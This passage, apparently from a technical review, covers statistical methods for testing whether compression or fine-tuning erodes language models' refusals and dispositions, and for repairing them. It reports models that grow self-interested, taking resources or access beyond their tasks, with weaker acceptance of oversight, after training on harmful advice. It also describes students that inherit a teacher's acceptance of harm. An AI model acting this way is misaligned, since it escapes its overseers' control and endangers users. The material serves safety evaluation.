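because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once with a probability above 95%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, while a requirement to refuse 99% of the time takes about 300. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n. The team should fix n in advance, since adding trials until the bound looks good makes it unreliable.

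The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the model always responds to a given prompt the same way, they count as only 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. Real cases lie between this extreme and full independence. In Kaplan's data, answers to paraphrases of the same question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three.

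An imperfect judge also weakens the bound. Kaplan's automatic judge recognised only 77% of the medical answers known to be harmful. With a judge like that, a run of n trials with no recorded failures bounds the true failure rate at 3/(0.77n), or about 3.9/n, so the team needs about 3,900 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The bound still covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it doesn't apply to a jailbreak that nobody included in the test.

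### Flipped answers and McNemar's test

Suppose the team runs both models on 1,000 dangerous requests. The new model complies with 40 that the old one refused, and refuses 38 that the old one answered. The refusal rate has fallen by just 0.2 percentage points, although the two models differ on 78 requests.

The usual test for such paired results is McNemar's. It ignores the 922 prompts on which the models agree and checks whether the other 78 split more unevenly than coin tosses would. A split of 40 to 38 gives a p-value of 0.91, so there is no sign of a change in either direction. A split of 50 to 28 gives about 0.02, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a net loss.

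McNemar's test can't detect changes that cancel out. The same 0.2-point drop could come from four losses and two gains or from 400 losses and 398 gains, and the test would find no significant difference in either case. It also treats all prompts as interchangeable, so it would give the same result if the 40 lost refusals included every pathogen request.

Some flips are only sampling noise. If a model refuses a certain prompt 90% of the time, two of its answers to that prompt will disagree 18% of the time. The old model should therefore run twice. If its two runs disagree on 75 of the 1,000 prompts, then 78 flips between the old and new models could easily be noise. If they disagree on only ten, the operation has probably changed many answers. The team can then collect 20 new answers from each model to each of the 40 prompts. A request that the old model refuses 20 times out of 20 and the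 new model refuses only three times is a real loss, regardless of how the average changed.

### Showing that two models are equivalent

A test with too few prompts rarely detects a difference, so a p-value of 0.91 does not show that the two models refuse equally often. On ten prompts, losing five refusals and gaining none would give a McNemar p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

To demonstrate equivalence, the team must declare a margin m, the largest difference it would accept, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than m and the other to rule out a gain larger than m. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

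For the 1,000 requests above, the standard error is about √0.078 / √1,000, or 0.88 percentage points. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.3. The models' refusal rates are therefore equivalent within two points but not shown to be equivalent within one. This equivalence applies only to the average rate, and the 78 flips remain.

Singh gives a formula for the number of prompts to plan for, assuming that the true difference is zero:

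n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

Here d is the share of prompts on which the two models' verdicts differ. The formula doesn't include the test's difficulty. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which compressed models typically differ from their originals on 14% of items, a two-point margin requires 2,164 items. GPQA is harder, but the models typically differ on only 4.8% of items, so 749 are enough. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required.

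These figures are too low to give the 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence that Singh intends. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test, but only a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both requires 1.282, which raises the number of items by 39%, to about 3,000 for MMLU. If the team is worried only about a loss of refusals and not a gain, it needs just one of the two tests, and Singh's figures are correct.

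Equivalence tests of this kind suit common behaviours. With 7.8% disagreement, showing that a loss is smaller than 0.1 percentage points would take about 480,000 prompts. A refusal that should almost never fail can be tested with far fewer prompts if they all exercise the refusal and the test requires a run of trials with no failures.

### An audit of claims about compressed models

Developers who release compressed models often describe the loss of quality as negligible. Singh audited 16 such claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, after excluding a seventeenth that did not meet the audit's criteria. None of the 16 had a numerical margin set in advance. None came with item-by-item outputs for the tasks in question, so outsiders could not repeat the paired comparison. Five came with too little information for any numerical assessment.

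Ten of the remaining 11 claims were tested on enough items, according to Singh's formula with a two-point margin. Whether the eleventh was depends on the assumed rate of disagreement. The correction to the formula raises every threshold, so the true count may be lower than ten. Even so, the main problem was missing information, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.

Singh reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons and found that the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy. Among older models compressed by volunteers, only 4.9% of comparisons demonstrated equivalence within two points, and 26.5% showed a significant difference. One vendor's newer models did better, with 17.2% demonstrating equivalence and 6.1% showing a significant difference. In both groups, most comparisons were too small to show either.

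The same problem affects the choice between two compressed versions of a model. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with both GPTQ and AWQ, using five different calibration samples from the same source, and scored them on two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, the better method depended on the calibration sample. In one of these, the two methods' average scores were 0.58 points apart, although on 17.7% of the items one method was right and the other wrong.

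The proposed remedy is a reporting standard under which developers would declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report the flips beside the net change, state how many items were tested and how many were required, and publish the item-by-item outputs. The standard also applies to refusals, but Singh's tables of required sizes do not, because they come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. To work out the required size for refusals, a team first has to measure the disagreement on its own refusal prompts.

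### Measuring drift in a disposition

A disposition is harder to test than a refusal because no single answer can show whether the model still has it. Kaplan's method requires checking the test's precision before relying on its results.

The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. One set of 30 questions covered self-interest, meaning whether the model takes resources or access that its task doesn't require. A second set of 30 covered acceptance of human oversight. A different model wrote six paraphrases of each question. A third set contained 35 harmful requests.

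To check for false alarms, Kaplan had every model version answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference was zero, but the 95% interval excluded zero in three of 120 comparisons. To check sensitivity, Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful.

The smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about three percentage points where the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points where its answers varied more. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. The test using harmful requests was much less sensitive, and the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Since precision improves with the square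 root of the number of questions, lowering this threshold from a typical 14.7 points to three would take about 840 requests instead of 35.

The table shows how Qwen's results on self-interest changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice. The last column gives the model's activation along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a share of the shift after fully harmful training.

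| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was equivalent to the comparison model within three points, but with reasoning off, the same model showed a 30-point drop. An equivalence result therefore holds only for the configuration tested, and a team should test every reasoning setting that users or operators can choose. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed the model's direct answers because the training examples contained no reasoning, but Kaplan did not test this explanation.

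A single overall score would also have missed the drift. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the average fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points.

Kaplan measured most effects against the version trained on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful content. But training on correct advice itself lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. A team that wants to know what it has lost must also compare the new model with the original, or its baseline will already include losses like these.

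### Estimating very low failure rates

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by direct sampling takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce this number by drawing answers from an altered model that fails more often. It corrects for the alteration by counting each harmful answer y as p(y)/q(y) of a failure, where p(y) is the answer's probability under the model being tested and q(y) is its probability under the altered model.

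Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and an unsafe version gives the same kinds of answer 20% of the time. In 500 direct samples, the team would expect 0.05 harmful answers, so it would probably see none. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, it would expect about 100, with an average weight of 0.0005, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that this approach matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the estimate will usually be too low if the tested model fails in ways that the unsafe version hardly ever does.

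*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no second model. It periodically examines partly written answers and shifts sampling effort towards those where the model's internal activations suggest that a failure is more likely. Weighted-ensemble methods keep the estimate unbiased by dividing an answer's weight among its copies.

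A team also needs to know how failure rates vary between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer to each prompt in a test set, then uses the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability likely to occur in deployment. It assumes that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of e⁻¹² and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻⁹, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The worst of a million prompts would then have a probability of about e⁻³·⁸, or 2%. This forecast depends on the power law continuing to hold at larger scales and on the test prompts resembling those in deployment.

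For models available only through a commercial interface, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe behaviour over a stated distribution of prompts. The researchers found close agreement with direct sampling where they ran both, but did not validate the method for much lower probabilities.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure by adversarial search doesn't show how often failures occur. Someone whose model has lost a refusal needs to know the failure rate, which describes the risk from ordinary use, and also whether a search can find a reliable jailbreak, since a determined attacker may need only one.

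### What internal readings and relearning add

A model's activations may show a change that its outputs don't. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal reading rose steadily with the share of harmful training, while the answers with reasoning on stayed the same. But training on correct advice alone caused a shift about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content, and it did not make the model more self-interested. Two training runs with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. A changed reading is therefore a reason to test more configurations, but is not by itself evidence of harm.

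Decoding text from a network's intermediate layers can also help to locate a loss. *Q-realign* applies this method to an aligned Llama-2 chat model, which refused nearly all malicious requests when decoded from the 20th layer or later. After fine-tuning on data with a higher share of malicious examples, fewer than 20% of the decoded answers were refusals even at the 30th layer. The damage in that model therefore affected layers before the final step of choosing words.

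If a behaviour seems to be gone, the relearning test that Lee, Foote and colleagues used on unlearned skills indicates how much of it remains. For a refusal, the new model's relearning speed can be compared with that of the version from before safety training. If the new model recovers much faster, this suggests that the operation suppressed the behaviour without erasing it, as the two timescales of forgetting allow. A short repair may then be enough, but until that repair is done, the current model is no safer than if the refusal had been erased.

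### Repairing a distilled model without its original data

A team can repair only a loss it has noticed, because every repair method needs something that defines the lost behaviour, such as dangerous prompts or pairs of better and worse answers.

Repeating the distillation with better data may be impossible, because the developers of a released student often don't publish the transfer set. Shubham and colleagues instead repair the student with a substitute collection of ordinary text and a small set of preferred and rejected answers. They look for the weights θ that minimise

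change in outputs on the substitute text + β · preference loss + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ are the student's current weights. The first term holds the model's ordinary behaviour in place, and the last keeps the weights close to where they were. The preference loss is

−log P(preferred) − α · log σ(log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

P is the model's probability for an answer, adjusted for length, and the odds of an answer are P/(1 − P). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first part of the loss makes the preferred answer more likely, and the second raises its odds relative to those of the rejected one.

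Rather than train step by step, Shubham and colleagues use an approximate solution that needs one update:

θ = θ₀ − β (G + λI)⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the preference loss, and G measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the outputs on the substitute text. The update mostly moves the weights in directions where this effect is weak, so ordinary outputs barely change. As with the drift budget of Jung and colleagues, these are the directions that the substitute text does not protect, so the repair could damage another rare behaviour that uses the same weights.

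The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 students with 120 to 760 million weights. Their scores improved by 5.3% to 8.6% on machine ethics (the tendency to prefer morally acceptable statements) and by 1.6% to 4.8% on truthfulness. Perplexity worsened by at most 1.6%. Results were similar for Qwen students with up to 1.2 billion weights.

These percentages are relative changes in log odds, not 5% to 9% increases in the number of acceptable answers. The largest gain in machine ethics, for example, was from −3.51 to −3.81 (lower is better), which multiplies the underlying odds by about 0.74. The main comparison is with the unrepaired student, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between student and teacher the repair removed. The tests did not cover refusals.

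### Realignment with two teachers

After compression or further training, the team usually still has the original model, which is a much better source for repair than a small set of preferences. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two teachers for a student that starts from the damaged model. On harmful prompts, the student learns to match the original model's probabilities. On examples of the new task, it learns to match the damaged model, which has the skill the team wants to keep. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm computes both losses on stored examples, not on text the student generates. To save computation, it compares probabilities individually only for the teacher's most probable tokens and adds the rest into one total.

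Guo and colleagues deliberately damaged models by fine-tuning them on 1,500 harmful examples mixed with examples of a task such as writing database queries. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 62.1% of harmful prompts after this training. Repairing the model with 1,500 examples, only 250 of them harmful prompts, reduced the figure to 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for the original model. Accuracy on database queries was 61.1% before the repair and 62.6% after. Adding a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights instead left harmful answers at 6.3%, and restoring some of the original weights left them at 30.9%.

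The results again depended on the prompt format. When the team repaired the model in a minimal text format but tested it in the chat format, where the damage had occurred, 26% to 42% of answers were still harmful, depending on how much data the repair used. A repair in the chat format also looked weaker when tested in the minimal format, where 19.7% of answers were harmful. But the original model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the same prompts in that format, so the repair had restored the original's behaviour fairly closely, including its existing weakness. Guo and colleagues instead take the higher rate in the minimal format as a sign that the repair is not durable.

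Dropping the task teacher hardly changed harmful compliance but lowered accuracy on database queries from 60.7% to 56.3%. A separate teacher trained only on clean task data raised accuracy to 69.2% but required another training run. These models had learned to comply with harmful requests from harmful examples, and the same treatment might work differently on models whose refusals faded during harmless training.

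### Realignment during quantisation

If the team is going to quantise a fine-tuned model anyway, it can try to restore refusals in the same step. *Q-realign* first trains a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original aligned model, to separate the activations of harmless and malicious prompts. It then adjusts the scaling and clipping that the quantiser applies to the fine-tuned model. On harmless prompts, the adjustment keeps each layer's output close to what it was. On malicious ones, it minimises

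log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the quantised activation and w and b define the classifier's boundary. The loss shrinks as h moves further onto the malicious side of the boundary, where the original model's refusals originate.

The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on general instructions, 0% to 20% of which were malicious. Quantising to 8 bits with the extra objective reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. With no malicious examples in the training data, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.1% to 0.8%, because there was little damage to repair. The procedure took about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

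The main results cover harmful answers and task accuracy, so they would not show whether the model refuses more harmless requests. That is a risk for a method that pushes activations towards refusal, so a team using it should test the model on the harmless near misses from its list. The largest model tested had nine billion weights.

### Preference training after distillation

Preference training can improve a disposition without removing all of a teacher's influence. Tang and Yen found this when they tried to correct student models that had acquired a teacher's tendency to accept harm. They used direct preference optimisation, either on general safety preferences or on pairs resembling the test's trade-off scenarios. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option.

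| Student | Teacher | Before | After general preferences | After targeted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 38.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% | 62.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 55.0% |

Both kinds of preference training raised harm avoidance in every student, but part of the inherited difference remained. With general preferences, the gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8, while the Granite students' gap shrank from 16.6 to 7.0. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on the required rate of harm avoidance. Granite's harm-accepting student ended well above where the original teacher's student began, so it might meet a fixed requirement even though the teacher's influence was still measurable.

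The improvement also had a drawback, because after general preference training the same Granite student chose the option that served its goal in 75.4% of scenarios where only property was at risk, down from 92.7%. Training on targeted preferences caused a smaller drop, to 84.8%, but did not significantly change how often any student complied with harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the students less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in all four students, and compliance with one collection of harmful requests rose from 7–21% to at least 60%. A team that trusted the dataset's label and didn't test the fine-tuned model would have deployed a far more dangerous model than the one it set out to repair.

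A repaired model has to go through the whole test again, including on the properties that were intact before the repair. This second round should use prompts that were not part of the repair, since a model can learn to refuse 250 familiar requests and still answer a new one.
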